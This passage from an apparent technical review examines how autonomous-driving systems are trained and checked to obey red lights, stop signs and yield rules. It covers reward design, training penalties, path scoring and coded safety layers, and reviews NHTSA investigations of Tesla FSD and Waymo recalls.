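reward at each step = (share of the route completed in that step, in %) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

The factors p lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the reward while the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive, with a final penalty T of 1 point. Most of the deterrent comes from losing the reward for the rest of the route. A car that runs a red light 30% of the way along loses the remaining 70 points plus the 1-point penalty. T has to stay small because the model crashes often early in training. With T = 1, a car that covers 2% of the route and then crashes still scores higher than one that never moves, but with T = 10 it would score lower, so staying parked would be better.

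CaRL scored 64 on Longest6 v2, compared with 22 for Roach and 73 for the rule-based program PDM-Lite. Most of CaRL's infractions were missed motorway exits and crashes with other cars that ran red lights, which suggests that running red lights is no longer one of CaRL's own main problems.

A model can learn from a reward only the rules that the reward includes. For the nuPlan simulator, Jaeger and colleagues removed stop signs from the model's input because nuPlan does not score them. CaRL scored 2.9% on TrafficSignBench, where it had no access to the sign rules, which is consistent with this limit.

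### Building the rules into the simulator

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-play simulator from the company Applied Intuition that checks whether cars obey traffic signals and stop signs. It records a red-light violation when the car's path crosses the stop line on red, but not when the car waits at the line. At a stop sign, the car must stay below a set speed for a randomly chosen time before crossing. The model's input states whether the car still has to stop or has already done so, so the model doesn't need to remember this.

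| Event | Tartu | TerraZero (cars) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or goal | +0.25 | +1 |
| Hitting another vehicle | up to −1, and 10% more for each m/s of speed | up to −3, and another −0.1 for each m/s |
| Crossing the line on red | up to −1 | −3, and another −0.1 for each m/s |
| Running a stop sign | none | −5 |
| Failing to yield | none | none |

In TerraZero, the penalty for running a stop sign is five times the reward for reaching a goal. The penalties for signals are the same for every car, whereas in Gigaflow and Tartu some cars receive only a small penalty for running a light. TerraZero's model may therefore get less practice with drivers who run red lights, which CaRL had trouble with. TerraZero partly makes up for this by having lights change independently, so two crossing roads can both have green and a car cannot rely on its own green light.

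Wu and colleagues report the highest score on a standard nuPlan test, 94.2 against 93.8 for Gigaflow. This doesn't show that their cars obey traffic lights, because nuPlan's score does not count red-light violations, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that running a light can even raise it. Wu and colleagues do not report how often their cars ran red lights or stop signs, so we don't know how well the penalties work.

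In their tests, a version trained on only five CARLA towns scored almost as well for safety on real city maps as versions trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes (0.722, against 0.740 for the best). If that holds for traffic lights too, the choice of map would explain little of the gap between Gigaflow and the Tartu models. But the safety score did not measure whether the policies obeyed lights, and none of them was tested in CARLA.

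### Why yielding is hard to reward

None of these systems has a listed penalty for failing to yield. The Tartu team say they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded. Checking whether a car ran a red light requires the car's position and the colour of the light, while checking whether it yielded also requires knowing what the other driver would have done if the car had waited.

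One could start from the Vienna Convention's definition, under which a driver must not force others to change speed abruptly. When a car on the side road crosses its line, the simulator could calculate how hard each main-road vehicle would have to brake to arrive just after the car has cleared the road:

braking needed = 2 × (v·t − d) / t²

Here v is the other vehicle's speed, d its distance from the crossing point, and t the time the car needs to clear it. If the result exceeds a threshold, the car loses points. For example, if a van is travelling at 50 km/h and the car needs 3.5 seconds, a van 45 metres away has to brake at 0.6 m/s², which is barely noticeable. At 30 metres it has to brake at 3 m/s², and the car clearly failed to yield. With a threshold of 1 m/s², as in the German formalisation, the car loses points if the van is closer than about 42 metres. With a threshold of 2 m/s²,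 that distance is about 36 metres.

This test would catch blatant cases, but it has several flaws. For example, it penalises the car for going when the van is about to turn off before the crossing point, even though the car may go in that case. This is easy to fix in a simulator, because the program has the van's planned route.

A harder problem is that the van may have slowed down already. Suppose the side-road car approaches fast and the van's driver, fearing a collision, eases off early. When the car crosses the line, the van is 45 metres away and travelling at only 8 metres per second, so it needs 5.6 seconds to arrive. The car therefore passes the test, although the van gave way. Many of the 37 Tartu conflicts in which the main-road car yielded might pass for the same reason.

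The simulator could run the scene again without the side-road car and check whether the van still slows down. This comes closer to the legal idea of compelling another driver, but takes more computation. In self-play, however, the same network drives both vehicles, and its training includes many side-road cars that pull out. If it has learned to slow down at every junction, the van will slow down in both runs and the test will find no difference. The test would therefore detect less as the cars get worse at respecting priority.

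A penalty for failing to yield also discourages the car from going at all, since it can avoid the penalty by waiting at the line until the road is completely empty. The reward for progress has to be large enough to offset this, and the right balance depends on how busy the road is.

Another approach is to put scripted cars on the main road that keep their speed, as TrafficSignBench does with its convoy. A side-road car that pulls out in front of them gets hit, so the ordinary collision penalty teaches the learner to yield. TerraZero already mixes scripted cars into its traffic, some of which use the Intelligent Driver Model. But such cars would not give way on side roads either, so the learner would learn that some cars never yield, rather than that the sign determines who should. The scripted cars would have to obey the signs themselves, so someone would still have to code the yield rule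 for the traffic, though not for the learner.

The Tartu team suggest combining self-play with recordings of human drivers. The combination looks more promising for yielding than for stop signs, because people who roll through a stop sign on an empty road usually wait when another car is coming.

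## Ways of building explicit rules back in

Engineers who train a model by imitation can still add a rule that it learns poorly from the recordings. They can put the rule into the training loss, use it to score candidate paths, check the planned path against it while the car drives, or have code take over braking. Rules applied closer to the braking command are harder for the network to override, but they require more information about the light at that moment.

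### Penalties in the training loss

In *What Matters to Enhance Traffic Rule Compliance of Imitation Learning*, Zhou, Sui and colleagues (2023) added three penalties to the training of P-CSG, an end-to-end model that plans four points half a second apart. They had noticed that the path loss hardly rises when a model runs a red light, and that the program P-CSG learned to copy sometimes ran red lights and stop signs.

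- **Red light:** c₁·max(0, y₁ − d) + … + c₄·max(0, y₄ − d). Here y₁ to y₄ are the distances of the four points ahead of the car, d is the distance to the stop line, and the weights c add up to 1. The penalty applies only if the car faces a red light.
- **Stop sign:** max(0, v − ε). Here v is the speed implied by the first two points, and ε is the highest speed that still passes as a stop.
- **Turning too fast:** sin(Δδ)·max(0, v − v_lb), where Δδ is the change in the car's direction and v_lb is a speed slow enough for any turn.

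The total loss adds 0.5 times each of the first two penalties and 0.05 times the third. Suppose the light is red, the line is 10 metres ahead and the model plans to continue at 8 metres per second. Its planned points lie at 4, 8, 12 and 16 metres, so the last two are 2 and 6 metres past the line. With equal weights the penalty is (2 + 6)/4 = 2, and the loss rises by 1. A plan that ends at 9 metres adds no penalty. Training uses the light's true state and the line's position, but the finished model has to work from its sensors.

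Zhou and colleagues tested several versions on long routes in one CARLA town:

| Version | Driving score | Red lights run per km | Stop signs run per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 37.3 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| All penalties, usual weights | 59.1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Red-light weight lowered to 0.3 | 56.8 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Red-light weight raised to 0.7 | 54.4 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Stop-sign violations disappeared, but red-light violations barely changed. The paper's main comparison reports 0.04 red-light violations per km for the model with the usual weights on the same test, so its figures are inconsistent. On Longest6, the model ran 0.21 red lights per km, more than the 0.16 of a TransFuser version without the penalty. The drop in red-light violations explains little of the 22-point gain in driving score. The test has ten routes of just over 2.5 km each, so 0.02 fewer violations per km is about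 one fewer in every two passes through the test.

The red-light penalty may have done so little because it is small relative to the path loss. Each metre between a planned point and the recorded one adds 1 to the path loss, but each metre beyond the line on red adds only another 0.125 if the four points count equally. If the network cannot tell red from green in some scenes, its loss without the penalty is lowest when it drives through if more than 50% of those scenes had a green light. The penalty raises that threshold only to about 53%. At a stop sign, moving the second point a metre forward raises the implied speed by 2 metres per second and the loss by 1, eight times the red-light penalty for the same distance.

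The same calculation applies when the recorded program ran the light. The path loss pulls the plan over the line much more strongly than the penalty pushes it back, so the model still learns to copy the violation. A larger penalty weight would change this, but Zhou and colleagues found that large weights made the driving worse in other situations.

### Scoring many paths

A planner can also propose many paths and pick one that keeps the rules. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra-MDP++*, built an end-to-end model that does this in four steps:

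1. A program groups 700,000 recorded paths by similarity and keeps a fixed set of 8,192, each four seconds long.
2. For every training scene, a simulator works out which of these paths would hit something, leave the road or break another rule. It uses the true map and the true positions of other vehicles.
3. The network learns to predict these results from camera images, with a separate output for each rule. Another output predicts how closely each path matches the human driver's.
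4. On the road, the network predicts all the scores, and the planner takes the path with the best weighted combination.

Coded rules are used here only to train the model, and none of them checks the path it chooses on the road. The original set had no rule about traffic lights. Li and colleagues added one, which fails a path if it goes over a crosswalk within four seconds while the light is red. Compliance rose from 99.9% to 100%, but TransFuser, which does not score paths, also reached 99.9% on this test. The test has too few scenes where a red light affects the result to show whether the new rule works.

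A learned score also depends on the network recognising the light correctly. For each rule, the planner adds −k·log(S) to a path's cost, where S is the predicted score and k is a weight. If the network recognises the red light and gives the path across the line a score of 0.01, the added cost is 4.6k. If it mistakes the light for green and predicts 0.95, the added cost is only 0.05k, and the car drives through.

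Whether later systems score traffic lights depends mostly on the benchmark they are trained for. The first version of NavSim has no traffic-light rule. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained DriveSTA, one of the strongest planners on that version, on six scores: collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort, driving direction and progress. Its best version reached 95.6 out of 100.

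DriveSTA also gets new training targets from these scores. A program bends and stretches the human driver's path, simulates the results and keeps a varied set of paths that score at least 0.95 and pass further checks, such as for direction and smoothness. None of the checks covers traffic lights. If the human stopped at a red light and the junction was empty, a path stretched past the stop line could pass them all and become a target.

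NavSim's second version has a traffic-light rule. *DriveWLA* (2026) gives the formula, which multiplies the rest of the score by the light score, so a path that fails the rule scores zero. A filter waives most rules, including this one, in any scene where the human driver also broke them. This keeps planners from being penalized because of wrong labels, which are common for lights in recorded data, but it also removes the penalty when both the planner and the human really ran the light.

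A high score for traffic-light compliance does not prove that a planner uses the lights. *Driving on Registers* (2026), the DrivoR paper, shows a car crossing a junction with traffic lights while the part of the network that scores the paths relies mainly on the rear camera. The paper suggests that training on a traffic-light score could help, but notes that DrivoR's compliance is already high. The example is a single scene, and the light may have influenced the plan earlier.

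Designers can add a scorer to a trained planner without retraining the planner. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) does this for two planners, one that proposes 20 paths and one that proposes 8, and training a scorer takes about 50 minutes on one graphics card. Adding a traffic-light rule this way would take little compute, but the scorer can't prevent a violation if every proposed path crosses the stop line on red.

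### Checking the path while driving

A run-time check can reject or change a planned path. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) adds one to DiffusionDrive, a planner that turns random noise into a path in two steps. It also adds loss terms during training to penalise paths that leave the road, come too close to other road users or change speed too abruptly. During driving, the software makes slightly altered copies of the planner's first choice, changing heading and speed by 5% and shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores them all against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and takes the safest.

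On NavSim's first version, the number of scenes with a score of zero fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. Nearly all of the drop came from paths that left the drivable area, which fell from 448 to 154. Other zero-score cases, such as collisions, fell only from 205 to 186. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the run-time check and how much from the extra training terms.

The rules did not cover traffic lights, and small corrections would seldom be enough to make a car obey one. At 50 km/h a car covers 56 metres in four seconds, or 53 metres if it drives 5% slower. If a red light's stop line is 40 metres ahead, every altered copy of the path still runs the light. The check would work only if the model's second or third choice of path happened to brake.

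An older system, SafetyNet, avoids this gap because it generates its own braking paths. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained a planner with structured input on 300 hours of human driving and put a coded "fallback layer" behind it. The layer rejects a path that:

- demands more of the car than it can physically do
- runs a red light or a stop sign, violates the right of way, or leaves the road
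- comes too close to where another road user will probably be.

If the network's planned path fails a check, the rule-based layer generates others that follow the lane, including emergency stops, and takes the acceptable one closest to the original. In simulation, collisions fell from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, but cases in which the car fell well behind the recorded human driver rose from 213.9 to 277.0. Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the layer was in control about 7.9% of the time.

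In one simulated case, the layer stopped the network from running a red light, and in another it made the car yield to a vehicle with priority. The paper gives no separate counts for either rule, so the 95% drop in collisions is weak evidence of better compliance at traffic lights.

### Code that can overrule the network

*Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes InterFuser, an end-to-end model that topped the CARLA Leaderboard in June 2022. InterFuser predicts a path for the car, where other road users are, what colour the light ahead is, and whether there is a stop sign. A hand-coded controller uses these predictions to limit the car's speed, and it makes an emergency stop if the light is not green or a stop sign is ahead.

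They then removed parts of the system one at a time, on long routes in the same town that Zhou and colleagues later used:

| Version | Red lights run per km | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.02 | 51.6 | 88.9% |
| Without the coded controller | 0.10 | 43.9 | 96.3% |
| With the controller, without the zoomed camera view | 0.10 | 49.2 | 89.6% |

With the controller, the car ran about a fifth as many red lights as without it. The standard deviations are about 0.02, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The car also completed a smaller share of the route with the controller. When Zhou and colleagues retested InterFuser, they also measured 0.02 red lights run per km, the lowest rate in their comparison. P-CSG ran no stop signs, but InterFuser ran 0.04 per km, so the coded stop did not always happen.

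The table's last row shows the effect of removing the zoomed view, a separate picture of the centre of the front camera's image that the network receives because CARLA's lights hang on the far side of the junction. Without this view, the code still contained the rule "stop if the light is not green", but the car ran as many red lights as it did when the rule was removed.

A short rule can also be wrong. InterFuser's controller treats yellow like red. Suppose the light turns yellow when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 10 metres from the line. Even braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 12 metres to stop, so it ends up past the line, whereas a human driver would have carried on. Autoware's manual has a separate rule for yellow for this reason.

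### The checker has to see the light too

As the InterFuser result illustrates, code can enforce a red light only if its input includes the light's color and whether the light governs the car's lane. Getting this information is the perception step of a modular system, so adding explicit rules brings back that step's failures.

In the earlier example of a junction, the car's own light is green and a red arrow is lit above the left-turn lane. If the checker receives only "red light ahead", it makes the car brake hard on green, which the driver behind may not expect. In Zhang and colleagues' test with VAD, collisions rose when a rule made this kind of error by stopping the car for any nearby red light. If the car is turning left instead and the checker receives only "green light ahead", it approves a path that runs the red arrow.

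Existing hybrids get the information their rules need in different ways. SafetyNet takes the colours of traffic lights from its perception system and the stop lines from a detailed map. DriveSafer also needs a map, as well as the car's position to within a fraction of a lane. In TrafficSignBench, the simulator supplies the sign's identity, so the planners don't have to recognise it. Even so, Smirnova and colleagues report that the planners with coded rules obeyed the sign in only 94.3% to 98.4% of scenes, and both obeyed it and reached the destination in 64.3% to 80.0%.

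A checker helps less if it fails in the same scenes as the network. Suppose a network runs 5 in 100 red lights and a separate light detector misses 2 in 100. If the errors are unrelated, both occur at only 1 red light in 1,000. If a low sun or a dirty lens causes both, the rate could be as high as 2 in 100. InterFuser uses the same network and image features to predict its path and the traffic light, so errors in the two are probably related. A detector with its own camera and training data would be a better safeguard.

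A red-light detector can also cause needless stops. If it mistakes 1 in 100 green lights for red, a car that passes 40 green lights on a long city drive has a one-in-three chance of at least one needless stop. Checking several frames before acting reduces these errors but delays braking when the light is red.

### Whether two systems are better than one

Supporters of hybrids argue that learned planners and coded rules have complementary strengths. Vitelli and colleagues point out that it is very difficult to write code that balances comfort, safety and progress in every situation as a person does, but much easier to code strict limits, such as not hitting things. A small layer that only catches bad plans is therefore easier to build than a complete coded planner, and the network behind it can keep improving with more data. Li and colleagues think that people overstate the divide between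 rule-based and learned planners, and that a network can learn from both human drivers and coded rules.

In SafetyNet's simulations, collisions stayed close to zero with the layer switched on, even when the network had trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues take this as evidence that developers could safely test immature planners. The result also suggests that much of the safety in those cases came from the layer.

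Critics object that adding a second system introduces new faults. Smirnova and colleagues warn that filtering paths after planning makes the software more complex and can fail in unfamiliar conditions, where violations are harder to detect and correct. Li and colleagues themselves describe rule-based planners as extremely unpredictable when their perception data is wrong, and the same criticism applies to a coded check.

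Some of these faults arise only when the network and the checker conflict. For example, a network may start to pull out at a yield sign, and a second later the checker may revise its estimate of an approaching van's speed and trigger a stop. The car is then left blocking the main road, which is worse than either waiting or going. Autoware's junction code stops checking beyond a certain point to avoid this, and a run-time check on a learned planner would need a similar exception.

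A veto can also leave the car in situations that the network has rarely encountered. If the layer stops the car at a red light that the network would have run, the car is stopped for a reason the network did not detect. A model prone to the inertia problem may then stay stopped on green, and a layer that can only forbid movement cannot restart it. SafetyNet's 29.5% rise in cases of falling behind fits this explanation, but Vitelli and colleagues attribute it to more conservative driving in general. InterFuser got stuck about equally often with and without its controller.

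The case for adding a coded layer is strongest for red lights. The rule is short, the correct response is almost always to brake before the line, and the one direct measurement shows a large drop in violations. The case is much weaker for yield signs, because the checker has to predict other vehicles' movements about as well as the planner does, and none of these studies reports how many failures to yield the code prevented.

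### Models that read the rules

All of these methods require an engineer to turn each rule into code or a formula. A model that could read a driver's handbook might make that unnecessary. In *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025), Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar tested how well language models know the rules. They used the official handbooks of all 50 US states and the District of Columbia to produce about 26,000 multiple-choice questions. For a second set of questions, they placed coloured cars at junctions without signs or lights in the CARLA simulator and asked who has the right of way, based on a picture of the scene. They also added 220 kinds of American road sign to the simulator.

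The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | T-junction, driver's view | Crossroads, driver's view | Crossroads, from above | Regulatory signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 93.8 |
| Mini-InternVL, a small open model | 27.8 | 26.0 | 25.7 | 64.1 |
| Mini-InternVL after training on such questions | 86.7 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 93.8 |

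GPT-4o recognised signs well but answered little more than half of the right-of-way questions correctly. It dates from 2024, so current models may do far better. The small model did about as well as guessing before training and outperformed GPT-4o afterwards, although its training used the same kind of simulated images as the test.

These questions cover only part of what driving demands. In the pictures, all the cars arrive at the same moment and nothing moves, so a model can answer from the general rules of priority without judging a gap in traffic. Text-only questions cover even less. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) tests models on theory questions for learner drivers in Ireland and Austria but excludes those that depend on an image, which leaves 625 of 890 Irish questions and 963 of 1,954 Austrian ones.

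Wei and colleagues also tested whether this knowledge affects driving plans. They trained two models only on their own questions, then had the models plan paths for recorded drives in nuScenes. The average distance from the human driver's path fell from 3.06 to 2.71 metres for one model and from 2.98 to 2.91 metres for the other. This was an open-loop test, which barely measures whether a model obeys red lights, so the improvement may have nothing to do with traffic rules.

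No published study seems to have run a closed-loop test of a model that reads the written rules and drives up to a red light or a yield sign. TrajWAM drives in CARLA, but it learned from recorded driving, not from a rulebook. Dagda and colleagues came closer by training a model on the UK's Highway Code, but a program supplied the rules and the model never drove. A model that reads the rules could fail even if it had learned them, just as the network in *RedLight-VLA* could usually name the light's colour but still planned some paths across the line on red.

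## The record on public roads

Evidence from public roads comes mostly from complaints, crash reports and recall notices. Unlike simulator tests, these seldom record which software drove the car or how many junctions it crossed. Many of these documents concern two American fleets, Tesla's and Waymo's. Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) to car owners, who must watch the road and step in when it makes a mistake. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

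### Red lights and Full Self-Driving

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 7 October 2025, after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws with the software engaged. The evaluation covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars, meaning every Tesla that has had FSD. Fourteen of the reports concern crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody. In NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency sorts the incidents into three groups:

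| What the car allegedly did | Complaints | Media reports | Carmaker's crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged or ran a red light | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entered, or tried to enter, lanes of oncoming traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Some complaints belong in more than one group. In some of the 25 reports about red lights, the driver complained only that the car's screen showed the wrong colour, not that the car ran the light. But in all six crash reports, the car drove into the junction on red and collided with another vehicle. Four of these crashes injured people.

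In at least some of the incidents, the car stopped completely before entering the junction. According to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, investigators concluded that the cameras may have recognised the light and the fault may lie in the decision to go. NHTSA drew no such conclusion in its opening document, and a stop is weak evidence that the software had read the light correctly. The car might have stopped behind another car, or read the light correctly and then mistaken the next lane's green arrow for its own. A model can also learn to set off on red from its training labels, as Chang and colleagues found in simulation.

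Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's police and transport authority, NHTSA said the problem might be repeatable and that Tesla had since taken action at the junction. A fault that recurs in one place probably has a local cause, such as an unusual arrangement of lamps or a map error. Tesla could have corrected the map, added an exception in code or retrained the network on recordings from Joppa. NHTSA does not say which, so the repair reveals little about how the system works.

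NHTSA's main question is whether a supervising driver has time to react. If a car waiting at a red light pulls away at 2 m/s², a driver who brakes hard (6 m/s²) after 1.5 seconds stops it within about 3 metres. A driver who had relaxed because the car was standing still, and who needs 3 seconds to react, stops it after 12 metres, in the middle of the crossing road. Both cars have run the light, but the first incident is officially recorded only if the driver complains.

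By 3 December 2025 the file had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). News of an investigation prompts owners to complain, so the rise in the total from 58 to 80 does not show that violations had become more common. In the letter, NHTSA also added railway crossings to the inquiry. Sina reports that in June 2025 a Tesla using FSD drove onto railway tracks in Pennsylvania, and a freight train hit it a few minutes after the people inside got out.

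Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave the company until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes. According to Sina, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, on 2 September 2026 and had not led to a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that a separate investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, moved to the next stage in March 2026 and covers about 3.2 million cars.

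### Which software was driving

NHTSA's evaluation covers every version of FSD, including those before version 12, in which Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a trained network. The agency's opening document does not divide the reports by version, so it does not show how many of these incidents were failures of end-to-end learning.

Similar faults existed before the change. In February 2023 Tesla recalled cars with the test version of FSD because the software could go straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction with a stop sign without fully stopping, or drive into a junction on a steady yellow without due caution (NHTSA, 2024). The table above also lists the first of these faults. A year earlier, Tesla had recalled a rolling-stop function that it had deliberately programmed into the software.

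NHTSA has asked Tesla for the software version, the map data version, and any alert the driver received for each incident. For each crash, it has also requested a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes how the system classified the traffic light, whether that classification conflicted with the map, and what action the system planned.

A timeline of the car's light readings and plans could show which step failed. If the log shows green when the light was red, the car misread the light or read the wrong one. If the log shows red but the car planned to go, the error was in turning the reading into a path, as sometimes happened in *RedLight-VLA*.

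The agency also asked Tesla to explain how the system perceives and responds to signals and how it uses map data. It is unclear from the opening document and the letter whether any code checks the output of Tesla's network before it reaches the brakes. Without knowing this, nobody outside the company can tell whether a car ran a red light because the network alone failed or because a safety layer failed too.

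### A death at a stop sign in New Jersey

On 6 July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, died. Local reports did not mention driver assistance. In September 2026 Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* matched the crash by place, month, car model and time to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The time in that report was within three minutes of the time in the police account.

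Carmakers must report crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In this report Tesla marked the system "Verified Engaged", but it blacked out the software version, the description of the crash and whether the road was one the system was approved for. The record therefore doesn't show whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for keeping a car in its lane.

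According to Electrek, the New Jersey car was more likely using FSD than basic Autopilot, because Autopilot does not respond to stop signs. But drivers also use Autopilot on roads with junctions. Sina reported that in August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash in which a car with Autopilot engaged ran a stop sign, killing one person and badly injuring another. If the New Jersey car was on Autopilot, it ran the sign because Autopilot is not designed to stop for signs, and the crash is not evidence about learned driving.

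Tesla's report also gives the car's speed before the crash as only 4 mph. That could fit either a rolling stop or a car that stopped and then pulled out in front of the Civic without giving way, although the police said the Tesla had not stopped. Electrek points out that such a low speed is hard to reconcile with a fatal impact, so the figure may come from a moment earlier. It also suggests, while calling this speculation, that the driver may have pressed the accelerator by mistake. The police investigation was still open when the article appeared.

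### School buses and a rule that misfired

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus but drove on too early. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and explained the cause in a filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

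Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no such trouble until a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on. For example, if a school bus stopped on a narrow street facing a robotaxi and the software predicted that the bus would pull out, it could calculate that the robotaxi was in the way and drive it past the bus.

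Waymo fixed this by stopping the software from putting this courtesy ahead of staying still for the bus. The company describes a separate prediction method and one goal taking priority over another, which fits software built in stages better than a single network that goes from camera images to a driving path. However, it does not specify in the filing which parts are trained and which are hand-written code. An improvement to one part made another misbehave, a common weakness of modular systems.

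Waymo identified the fault in October, decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, since installation took 12 days. NHTSA had meanwhile opened its own evaluation because of a media report about a single bus, as it told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

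A 2026 recall over freeway construction zones involved a similar conflict between goals. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the fault partly to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and partly to cars not recognising the construction zone.

### When a police officer overrides the light

On 20 November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had solved one problem before filing and was still working on the other.

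When an officer directs traffic at a junction, the officer's signals override the traffic lights, so a car that follows a green light against an officer's raised hand is in the wrong. The software has to notice a person standing in the road, work out that this person has authority, understand the gesture and keep obeying it after the arm comes down. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that this is harder when the car loses sight of the officer or when the person waving it through a red light is not an officer.

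Neither modular nor end-to-end driving systems have an obvious way to handle these cases. A modular system would need a rule for each one, while an end-to-end model would have to learn them from recordings in which officers rarely appear and which usually show a driver going on green. The simulation tests described earlier would not reveal the problem, because CARLA's checkers do not cover hand signals and would deduct points from a car that followed an officer's wave through a red light.

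Another instruction of this kind is the rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back, with no sign or signal to mark the closure. One Waymo car tried to overtake such a roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country.

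In the school-bus and hand-signal recalls and some of the Tesla incidents, the car stopped and then set off before it was allowed to. People, too, find it easier to see that a control is there than to know when it no longer applies, but a person who is unsure can usually ask or wait for a wave.

### How people compare

Human drivers also run red lights, so a count of violations means little without a comparison. Rivers reports that Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Axios in December 2025 that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer.

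These comparisons are Waymo's own, and the differences are large enough that moderate errors in the human baseline would not reverse them. But they cover serious or pedestrian crashes from every cause, so they don't measure how well the cars obey signs and lights. A car that is very good at avoiding other road users can break many rules before anyone gets hurt. The school-bus fault, for example, led to 12 citations but no collisions, so it left Waymo's crash rate unchanged.

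According to Sina, Tesla reports one major collision for every 5.3 million miles driven with FSD and says this is better than the human average. Critics object that drivers tend to use such systems on easier roads. A letter from Senator Markey's office adds that Tesla compares its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older on average and lacks many modern safety features. Crashes that an attentive driver prevented while supervising FSD also count in the software's favor.

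Red-light deaths are so rare that comparing FSD with average drivers would take billions of miles of driving. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the 1,086 red-light deaths of 2023 come to about one for every 3 billion miles. Tesla had counted more than 10 billion miles with FSD by May 2026, and average drivers would have about three such deaths over that distance. Even if FSD had caused none, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be about three deaths in 10 billion miles. That would barely show that FSD, with a person watching, was no worse than the average driver.

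Violations are far more common than deaths, but few of them are reported to a regulator. If 1 billion of those miles were on city streets with one traffic light per mile, people would have run about 450,000 red lights at the lowest human rate in the Iowa study, 0.45 violations per 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA had 25 reports about red lights when it opened its evaluation. Tesla had driven fewer miles by then, but no plausible correction would close so large a gap. It is much more likely that hardly anyone reports a red light that a car ran without harm than that the software is thousands of times better than people. Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to respond because it had about 8,313 records to check by hand, according to Sina, though many may turn out to be irrelevant.

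Recent crash counts may also be too low, because Tesla filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). In its own safety figures, Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of it, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. The difference probably matters little at junctions, because a car that enters on red usually collides within a few seconds or not at all.

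Even a correct violation rate may describe software that is no longer in use. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared in one release and was gone from the fleet within three months, so an average over several years would hide it almost completely. Results for an old version of FSD may likewise be a poor guide to the current one. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles its cars drove each month with FSD engaged. Combined with the software version for each incident, those figures would allow a first estimate of how often each version breaks the rules, counting only reported violations.
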